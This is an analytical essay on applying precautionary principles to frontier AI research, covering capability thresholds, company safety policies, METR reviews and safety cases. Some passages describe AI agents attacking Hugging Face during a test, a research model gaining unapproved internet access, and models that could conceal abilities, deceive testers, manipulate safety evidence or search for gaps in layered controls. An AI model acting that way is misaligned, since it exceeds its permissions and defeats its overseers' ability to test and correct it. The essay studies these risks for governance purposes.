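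Still, the ability to spread doesn't make something dangerous. The Parrott Lab, a crop research laboratory, objects that the argument against modified crops ignores biological realities and depends on an unlikely chain of events. A modified crop would have to become so desirable that farmers planted it all over the world, and a new disease would then have to destroy it and starve humanity. Similarly, billions of people could use the same AI model without coming to any harm. The fear of extinction also depends on an AI turning on people, and the argument from ruin gives no reason to think one would.

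Taleb and colleagues point out that doubts about a model's predictions widen the range of possible outcomes, including the worst ones, so people who distrust forecasts of disaster should be more cautious. By this reasoning, Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction estimates is no reason to be less cautious. Someone could reply that they doubt whether the danger exists at all, not just how large it is, but they would then need grounds for thinking the chance is negligible.

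### Whether precaution forbids itself

Sunstein's best-known objection is to a strong principle that requires regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Because regulation and inaction both carry risks, he concludes that the principle threatens to paralyse people by "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". If AI research were halted, for example, people might die of diseases that AI could have cured.

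Weak versions such as Rio's avoid this problem, but Sunstein considers them trivial because everyone already agrees that precautions don't require absolute proof. Steel calls this pair of criticisms the dilemma objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answers the charge of triviality by arguing that a rule against using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction has real consequences. It excludes any decision method that leaves people unable to act when they lack numerical probabilities, as cost-benefit analysis can. In many historical cases, people have also used the lack of proof to argue against regulation.

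The charge of incoherence is harder to answer. Demanding better evidence before the principle applies isn't enough, because a precaution's side effects may meet the higher standard too. People also can't ignore side effects. A hospital that gives surgical patients antibiotics to prevent infections, for example, still has to consider that heavy use breeds resistant bacteria.

Steel's solution is to require that precautions be proportionate, which involves consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle can't recommend against a precaution it also recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. To construct a version, people first choose a safety target and count any failure to meet it as the harm. They then set the required evidence of a threat as low as they can while keeping the advice consistent.

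For AI, much depends on the harm they choose.

| Harm to avoid | Precaution | Is it consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Many deaths | Permanent ban on superhuman AI | Probably not, because people might die for lack of treatments that AI would have found |
| Extinction | Permanent ban on superhuman AI | Doubtful, because other threats of extinction add up over centuries and AI might have removed them |
| Extinction | Worldwide pause of a few years | Probably, because other causes are unlikely to end humanity in so short a time |
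| Extinction | Pause by one careful company | Only if it doesn't help a careless rival to build superhuman AI first |

A worldwide pause would also have to be the least burdensome way of meeting the target. If developers could reliably detect a dangerous model before it did damage, testing would be enough and a pause would waste time. But testing doesn't meet the target if it can miss a model that conceals its intentions, so its lighter burden would then be irrelevant.

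The philosopher Martin Peterson argues mathematically that the principle is incoherent as a decision rule once it is stated precisely (described in Stewart 2025, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*). Randall replies that this argument assumes people can list every possible outcome and judge which are more likely. Precautionary principles are mainly for situations where people can't do this, and superhuman AI is such a situation.

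### Which threats are plausible enough

Defenders of the principle usually say that a threat needn't be proven but must be plausible, so that no one can trigger the principle just by imagining a disaster. The philosopher David Resnik requires scientific arguments for the threat, which people can judge by asking whether the hypothesis is logically coherent, explains what we know, and has precedents or close analogies. He distinguishes plausible from probable, so people can take precautions without knowing the odds. This standard admits many remote threats, including some that people think almost impossible, so Resnik also requires the response to be reasonable and proportionate.

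The fear that a collider would create a strangelet that consumed the planet rested on a coherent mechanism, but physicists had good evidence against it from theory and from the survival of the Moon and stars. The fear of superhuman AI also rests on a coherent mechanism, and on an analogy with what humans have done to other species. Superhuman AI has no precedent, and critics have so far raised obstacles and doubts but have not refuted the fear. That seems enough to justify inexpensive precautions such as testing and monitoring. Whether it justifies a ban depends on how much people would lose from one.

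Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas, accepts that the possible harm from AI is serious enough to trigger a precautionary principle, but questions whether the scientific knowledge is strong enough. It concludes that the principle probably doesn't help much, and that people need more factual certainty to strike the right balance. That is reasonable if there is time to gather the facts, but if development continues in the meantime, waiting for certainty is the mistake that precautionary principles are supposed to prevent.

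Putting a number on plausibility may not help. In the debate over whether AI systems can suffer, the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes taking precautions once the chance that they can is "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland (2026) objects in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* that the estimates have such wide margins of error that nobody could say confidently which side of the threshold a system was on. Estimates of extinction risk have the same weakness. If a law applied only when the risk exceeded 1%, superforecasters and AI researchers would disagree about whether it applied, because their median estimates fall on opposite sides of 1%.

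### What people give up by being careful

Critics also object that applying precautionary principles means considering the harm a technology might do and ignoring the good. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial while its existential risks are speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more before regulating those risks. Supporters of permissionless innovation and the proactionary principle have based rival policies on similar concerns.

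The complaint that precaution ignores benefits fits some versions of the principle better than others. Taleb's rule does ignore them once ruin is possible. The Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures, and Sunstein wants regulators to choose the least costly way to prevent a catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues stress that choosing the least costly way is different from cost-benefit analysis. Someone who insists on a fire escape can look for the cheapest safe one without calculating whether the residents' lives are worth the money.

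Another decision rule, minimax regret, counts forgone benefits directly. Regret is the difference between what people get and the best they could have got in the same circumstances, and under this rule they choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson compares it with maximin in the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would do some harm to animals that drink from it. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

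| Choice | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

The maximin choice is to do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. The minimax regret choice is to add the iron, because the worst mistake would be failing to save a lake that the iron would have saved. Hansson thinks maximin is the more precautionary rule, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

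For AI, the two rules lead to the same decision if building it might cause extinction and not building it would only make people somewhat less prosperous. They may lead to different decisions if AI might also avert some other mortal danger, because building it could then either save people or make matters worse.

### One model or the whole series

Precautionary principles don't specify which decision people should apply them to, and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh considers this a serious problem for AI. One slightly more advanced model adds very little to the risk of extinction, and its benefits may be large. A regulator who considers only that model may find that the principle doesn't apply, and that there are good reasons to let the developer proceed. Regulators who judge each model this way could approve every model in a series, even if the total risk is high enough that the same principle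 would forbid the series as a whole.

Knowing that the total is close to a limit doesn't solve the problem, because the limit is usually vague and one more model never seems to make the difference. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the wider view, given how they have handled climate change.

A regulator could limit the total risk and require each developer to show how much of that limit a new model would use. This would at least prevent companies from judging every model in isolation, but no one has a reliable way to measure the risk. It would be easier to require a review before models reach particular abilities, such as carrying out AI research without human help. Developers would then have to justify a large step instead of many small ones.

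Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on dangerous AI. In reply, Vredenburgh agrees that reflection is unlikely to succeed, but sees two difficulties with relying on accidents. First, a regulator who left safety rules weak in the hope of a useful disaster would use its victims as a mere means to protect other people. Second, some dangers may develop without early warning. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually reduced the cash they held in reserve, but those that ran short could borrow from others, so nothing forced regulators to act until the whole system was fragile. Societies that come to depend on AI could become fragile in the same way.

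### Whether international law requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They claim that precaution has become a general principle of international law, since treaties on climate change, the oceans, biodiversity and chemicals all include it. They compare AI with the early climate negotiations, when the ambassador of Vanuatu said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why small islands couldn't wait for conclusive evidence.

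Druzin and colleagues also appeal to the right to life. Human rights law binds states, not companies, but it requires states to protect people, including those in other countries, from dangers that companies create. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if no one dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied similar duties to dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. For AI, Druzin and colleagues infer that governments must assess the danger and set up a legal framework to license and supervise the work.

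Several steps in this argument are uncertain. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law, and at least one scholar thinks it applies only to the environment. When the Human Rights Committee explicitly endorsed a precautionary approach, it was discussing environmental damage and climate change. Waste sites and reservoirs are familiar hazards, but experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. In cases about protecting particular individuals, the European court has asked for evidence of a "real and immediate risk".

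A precautionary principle would demand the most of AI companies if it shifted the burden of proof to them, but this requirement has the least support. Druzin and colleagues think the shift would be logical, because developers have the best information about their systems, but they acknowledge that too few states accept it. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach didn't reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it.

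The law gives firmer support to the weaker conclusion that states are allowed to take precautions. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that governments could rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when setting health policy. A country that restricted dangerous AI products could use the same reasoning to defend itself against a trade complaint. Even a state that accepted the full duty could decide how to regulate, because Druzin and colleagues don't specify a form of regulation. It could license developers, require tests or halt frontier research.

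## Capability thresholds and the burden of proving safety

Nobody can enforce a rule against "dangerous AI research" without a way to tell which research is dangerous. The rule needs a trigger, which is a checkable fact about a project, and it must specify who then has to prove what. One kind of trigger is a capability threshold, a level of ability above which stricter rules apply. They take effect once a model reaches that level or its developer expects it to.

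### Computing power, measured ability and expected ability

The simplest trigger is the amount of computation used in a training run. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and can estimate the total before the run begins. A limit on computation can therefore stop developers before they train a dangerous model. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, because large runs need thousands of expensive chips.

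However, computing power measures a project's size, not its danger, and the relationship between the two changes over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models each year.

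A rule based on measured ability comes closer to what people fear. Evaluators test whether a model can, for example, break into networks or do a researcher's job. But they need a model to test, so the rule can't take effect until training is at least partly complete. They may also miss some of what the model can do. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and counting the best one, according to the company's history of its safety policy (Anthropic (2026)).

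One remedy is a safety margin. Anthropic once intended its tests to give enough warning to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but it dropped that goal because nobody could confidently predict how large the margin should be.

The third kind of trigger is expected ability. A developer forecasts what its next models will be able to do and applies the stricter rules in advance. This trigger can take effect before training and doesn't depend on the size of the training run. Its weakness is that the company with the best information for making the forecast also has the most to lose if the forecast is alarming.

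| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Earliest point at which it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Every very large run, including harmless ones | Smaller runs that use better methods | Before training |
| Measured ability | Dangerous skills that appear in tests | Skills that testers fail to bring out or that the model conceals | During training |
| Expected ability | Dangerous skills that forecasters see coming | Sudden jumps, and dangers that an interested forecaster plays down | Before training |

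### The rules at the end of 2026

Current laws mostly use computing power to decide which developers they cover, while the companies' own policies use a model's abilities to decide which safeguards it needs. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

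The main company policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025).

| Rule | Trigger | How it describes the danger | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Over 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Release, and some risks from internal use |
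| New York | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of 15 days |
| EU code | Over 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | Loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Development, release and use |
| Anthropic | Measured or expected ability | The most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Released models and the riskiest internal ones |
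| OpenAI | Measured ability, at two levels | "The death or grave injury of thousands of people", or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Deployment at the High level, development at the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind | Measured ability | Among other dangers, misaligned models that interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down | Release, and some large-scale internal use |

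Only Anthropic's definition refers to threats to humanity's existence. Under California's definition, an accident that kills 60 people and one that kills everyone are both catastrophes, and a developer has the same duties for both. The developer must publish a plan for managing such risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to start a training run.

The EU code has stricter wording. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable, but they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves.

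Coverage of internal use is patchy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a process for assessing risks under the Californian and European rules. The process covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it.

### A draft agreement with an earlier stopping point

Scher and the other MIRI researchers who wrote the draft agreement want governments to stop much earlier. They define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". They would prefer to limit ability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they limit computing power instead. They set the limits low because a limit that was too high could be fatal.

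| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, over 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ | Banned |
| Between 10²² and the relevant ban | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Under 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

Companies already train models above these limits. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s need about a week for 10²² operations and about two years for 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster couldn't complete a banned run quickly.

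The draft also bans some research that involves no large training run, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But if training methods kept improving threefold each year, ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of normal progress.

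This ban covers theoretical work that endangers nobody by itself. The case for the ban is that limits on training can't last without it. That is a reason to restrict the work, but not to class it as an experiment on humanity.

Scher and colleagues want to stop training before it produces a dangerous model, because controlling the model afterwards would be much harder. Once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, inspectors would have to watch everything people did with it. Their draft lets people keep using existing AI, partly because in August 2025 the models didn't clearly seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker after the past year.

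### AI that speeds up AI research

Faster AI research doesn't kill anyone directly, but it could shorten the time between a model that people can control and one that they can't. Because most of this research happens inside companies, it is hard to cover with any rule that takes effect at release.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research skills to themselves. The usual reasons were that releasing such a model would help competitors, and that a company might gain more by using its limited chips for its own research. Others thought companies would need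 the revenue from selling access.

The 25 participants were split on whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that trigger a strong response when a developer crosses them, but almost all favoured more transparency. The sample was small and may not be typical, since 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at the leading companies.

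Anthropic has a threshold for this danger, which a model can reach in two ways. One is to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall abilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
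2. It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of this.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might achieve much less, because other things could hold them back.

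In February 2026 the company wrote that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. It has since revised the definition twice, and acknowledges that the start of dramatic self-improvement has "proven difficult to operationalize".

In August, Anthropic's public risk report estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the confidential version, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

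METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

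METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Both points support the second and third parts of Anthropic's test, but they are weaker evidence about messy real-world work because most of the data came from tasks with clear answers.

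The first part of the test requires a factor of two, and METR's interval runs from well below that to well above it, so these measurements alone could not show whether Anthropic had met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

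The words "or expects" in the policy settled whether the threshold had been met. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. If the policy had referred only to observed progress, the company could have kept debating whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1 while its models improved.

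### What happened after the warnings

Under Anthropic's current policy, meeting the threshold doesn't stop research. The company's plans at that point include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work, and risk reports that outsiders review. It promises to delay development only in certain cases. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. Another is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

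Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went further. The 2025 version described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, points out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, but accepts that readers could easily have thought the commitment was binding.

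Companies have still slowed down several times this year. In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Many computing jobs then stayed on hold until the company could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The Critical level worked as a measured trigger should, because it influenced a decision during development, before the company had firm results.

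OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic would delay its next training run by at least six weeks. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. This last measure is small, but it deals directly with internal use, which most of the laws barely address.

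Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, as does work at other companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models two kinds of danger: one that builds up for every month that people run a capable model, and one that comes with each increase in ability. Slowing research adds months of the first and leaves the second unchanged, so a delay makes people safer only if safety research progresses enough in the meantime. In Gan's main scenario, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51% without delaying new capabilities. The numbers are assumptions, but they show why the length of a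 pause is a poor measure of its value.

### What a safety case has to show

A capability threshold determines when a developer has to prove that a system is safe. The proof could take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms. A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence that critics can challenge.

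Suppose a company claims that a new model won't sabotage its research while staff use it. Anthropic's policy suggests several kinds of evidence for such a claim:

- **Inability.** Tests show that the model couldn't carry out serious sabotage without someone noticing.
- **Control.** The company limits what the model can reach and monitors what it does, so an attempt would fail.
- **Alignment.** The model isn't inclined to deceive or sabotage anyone in the first place.

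OpenAI has proposed requiring safety cases during frontier training and has introduced them in its own work, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The developer therefore has to prove safety and also judges whether the proof is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Scher and colleagues would take that decision away from companies. Under their draft, either inspector could refuse a run, and anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

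METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage from two of its models was "very low but not negligible". In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in a later Anthropic report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey was little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

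In an October 2026 review, METR considered whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

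Low capability is a good reason to think a model is safe today. But frontier research aims to make models more capable, and each advance weakens that reason. If a model becomes able to do serious damage while the case that it is aligned is still far from adequate, the developer will have only its controls over the model to rely on.

Outsiders also have trouble checking these arguments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Redacting it may be responsible, but the public, which shares the risk, has to trust METR's judgment without seeing that evidence.

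### Why passing tests is not proof

Häggström argues that tests can't establish that an advanced AI is safe. Tests can show that it has a dangerous ability, but a tester who finds none may have looked in the wrong place. A capable model might also recognise the test and hide what it can do or how it would behave.

Even with an honest model, ruling out very rare failures takes a very large number of tests. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. Testing could not come close to confirming that a risk to everyone is below Kent's limit of one in a million billion each year.

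More trials don't help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Engineers have a related problem with bridges, which they can't load to the point of collapse before opening. But a bridge behaves the same during an inspection, and engineers can rely on well-tested theories of steel and concrete, while nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

Tests are still useful. Failing one is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, and passing a hard one can justify a bit more trust. Häggström's argument is mainly a problem for a company that treats passing every test as enough to release a model or start a larger training run.

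### Evidence about a system stronger than its testers

A safety case is hardest to make for a system that is more capable than the people assessing it. Anthropic acknowledges that by the time AI can automate AI research, it may also be producing much of the evidence about its own safety. The company's policy therefore recommends very high standards at that point, including a careful check of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

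The argument that an AI is safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe will be the first to fail, since a superhuman AI is by definition able to do most things that people can. The argument that people can control it may hold for longer. People can restrict a system that is cleverer than they are, much as a bank can stop a brilliant employee from moving money without a second signature. If three safeguards each miss one attempt in a hundred, and their failures are independent, all three will miss the same attempt only once in a million. But that calculation changes when the system looks for weaknesses, because a superhuman AI could search for the one attempt that gets past all three.

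A clean record isn't enough to show that a system is aligned, because a deceptive system would have one too. Auditors who reliably find goals that colleagues have planted in a model deserve some trust. But a goal that arose by accident might be harder to find than a planted one, and a stronger model might be better at hiding it.

Correct forecasts of how stronger models behave could provide better evidence, especially if researchers published them before training and outsiders checked the results. Even then, researchers couldn't be sure that their forecasts would hold for a model that could take over, since a deceptive AI might change its behaviour only once it had that ability. They could reduce this uncertainty if they understood a model's internal workings well enough to explain why each forecast came true.

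Scher and colleagues warn that if a company has AI do this safety research, early systems may not be able to solve the problem, while more capable ones are more dangerous to rely on. People would also need some assurance that the AI doing the work was aligned or under control, which is what the research is meant to help establish. AI could still help with problems whose answers are easier for people to check than to find. For example, a computer can verify a mathematical proof no matter who wrote it, but nobody knows how to state "this system will not harm people" as a theorem.

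Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions only after alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call for "justified confidence" before anyone builds a system that could cause extinction, which they think could take decades of research. Their standard is demanding but doesn't require certainty, which no engineer could provide for any technology. Someone must still decide how much confidence is enough, and a developer eager to continue will probably be satisfied sooner than the people it puts at risk.

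## Arguments against restricting frontier research

Opponents of limits on frontier research object for different reasons. Some deny that the research threatens everyone's survival. Some accept that it might, but think people should be free to do it until someone makes a strong case that it is dangerous. Others would stop it if they could, but expect any realistic attempt to fail or make matters worse. A good reply to one group may not answer another. For example, proof that superhuman AI is dangerous wouldn't persuade someone to support limits if they think a rival will build it regardless.

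| Argument | What it denies | What has to be true for it to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| People should be free to innovate | That the research is impermissible | Mistakes stay small enough to correct |
| AI is a normal technology | That the research is an experiment with extinction-level risk | Dangerous AI would fail in minor uses before it could do great harm |
| Rivals will race ahead | That limits would help | Nobody can make restraint by all sides believable |
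| Safety work needs stronger models | That limits would help | Existing models can't teach researchers enough |
| Enforcement is dangerous | That limits would do more good than harm | Governments would need very intrusive powers, or the lost benefits would be very large |

### Freedom to innovate

The philosopher Max More drafted the proactionary principle in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle. The revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), places the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. Under the principle, officials should count the benefits lost to a restriction as fully as the harms avoided, and should consider one only if the harm is probable and severe enough to be significant. They should handle most side effects through compensation and repair. More argues that a society that had always followed the precautionary principle would have no electricity,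 X-rays or chlorinated water. On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly adds that leaving things as they are also has downsides, which may become visible only later.

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer defends a similar default, which he calls permissionless innovation. Under this default, people may try out new technologies without asking permission first, unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and society deals with most problems as they arise.

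The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best theoretical case for this outlook in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people can't foresee most dangers, and that they become safer by running many trials, learning from the errors, and building the wealth and knowledge to cope with surprises, an ability he called resilience. He also pointed out that danger and safety often come from the same act. Joggers slightly raise their risk of a heart attack during each run but lower it overall, so a rule against risky exercise would make them less safe.

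History partly supports the view that people can learn from dangerous technologies through experience. People learned how harmful leaded petrol and CFCs were by using them for decades, and then largely gave them up. Both did terrible harm, but people survived to apply what they had learned.

Wildavsky saw trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid larger ones. This works only if the trials themselves carry only small dangers, an objection the philosopher Robert Goodin had already raised in 1980 about nuclear power. Frontier research meets this condition only until the first critical try, when an error would be final, so Wildavsky's argument supports building and studying weaker models but not continuing to that point.

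*The Proactionary Principle* gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones, which seems to favour caution about extinction. But it also puts proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones and immediate threats ahead of distant ones. Two people could follow it faithfully and disagree about AI, since each would have to decide whether the probability of extinction is significant. Even a low estimate may count as significant. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 would mean about 30 million expected deaths in today's population, though such estimates are unreliable.

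Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, criticises More's later writing on AI on different grounds, objecting to its implication that people can only stop advanced AI or hurry towards it. A limit on the largest training runs, for instance, would leave most people who work with AI as free as they are now. Someone can value the freedom to innovate very highly and still accept restrictions on a few companies.

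### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the classification of frontier research as an experiment with extinction-level risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will transform society much as earlier technologies did, at a pace set by how quickly people and organisations can change. They argue that the main dangers come from how people use AI and who gains power from it. They therefore favour putting most defences where harm would occur, through measures such as email filters, secure software and controls on dangerous biological materials.

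Some opponents of restrictions call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could reveal whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but this number reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones resolved the question. By contrast, further observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty about the chance of nuclear war.

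A risk that may turn out to be zero still counts as an extinction-level risk until someone shows that it is negligible. The asteroid comparison is also incomplete, because astronomers could keep measuring YR4 without bringing it closer, while researchers may be unable to learn some things about superhuman AI without building it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's more important argument is that an AI system has to perform well in minor decisions before anyone trusts it with major ones. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and progress in AI also makes deception easier to detect.

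A misaligned system might also take power that nobody had given it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had decided whether to trust them, so gradual adoption offered no protection. In another way, the attack fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account quite well, because the agents misbehaved while still weak, did minimal damage, and prompted OpenAI to pause some work and improve its security. But they weren't waiting for a chance to take control, so their early failure is little evidence that a system with that aim would also fail early.

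Other sceptics point to the origins of the fear and to past predictions that failed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debate to the science fiction of the 1990s. An origin in fiction doesn't make the fear unfounded, however. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* recalls earlier prophecies, such as Bertrand Russell's remark in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Such failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but they are weaker evidence that extinction won't happen, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of it.

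Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework through the events of 2026, but with an explicit condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He took this possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. He gave the talk in the same week as the Hugging Face attack, so his later statements are better evidence of his view since the attack. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), he still presented AI as close enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to learn from them.

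Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make the fullest recent case against restrictions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announces a new research organisation called STABL. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research. They think it can't yet, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat slower capability progress as the main way to keep society safe. They want resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, to become central.

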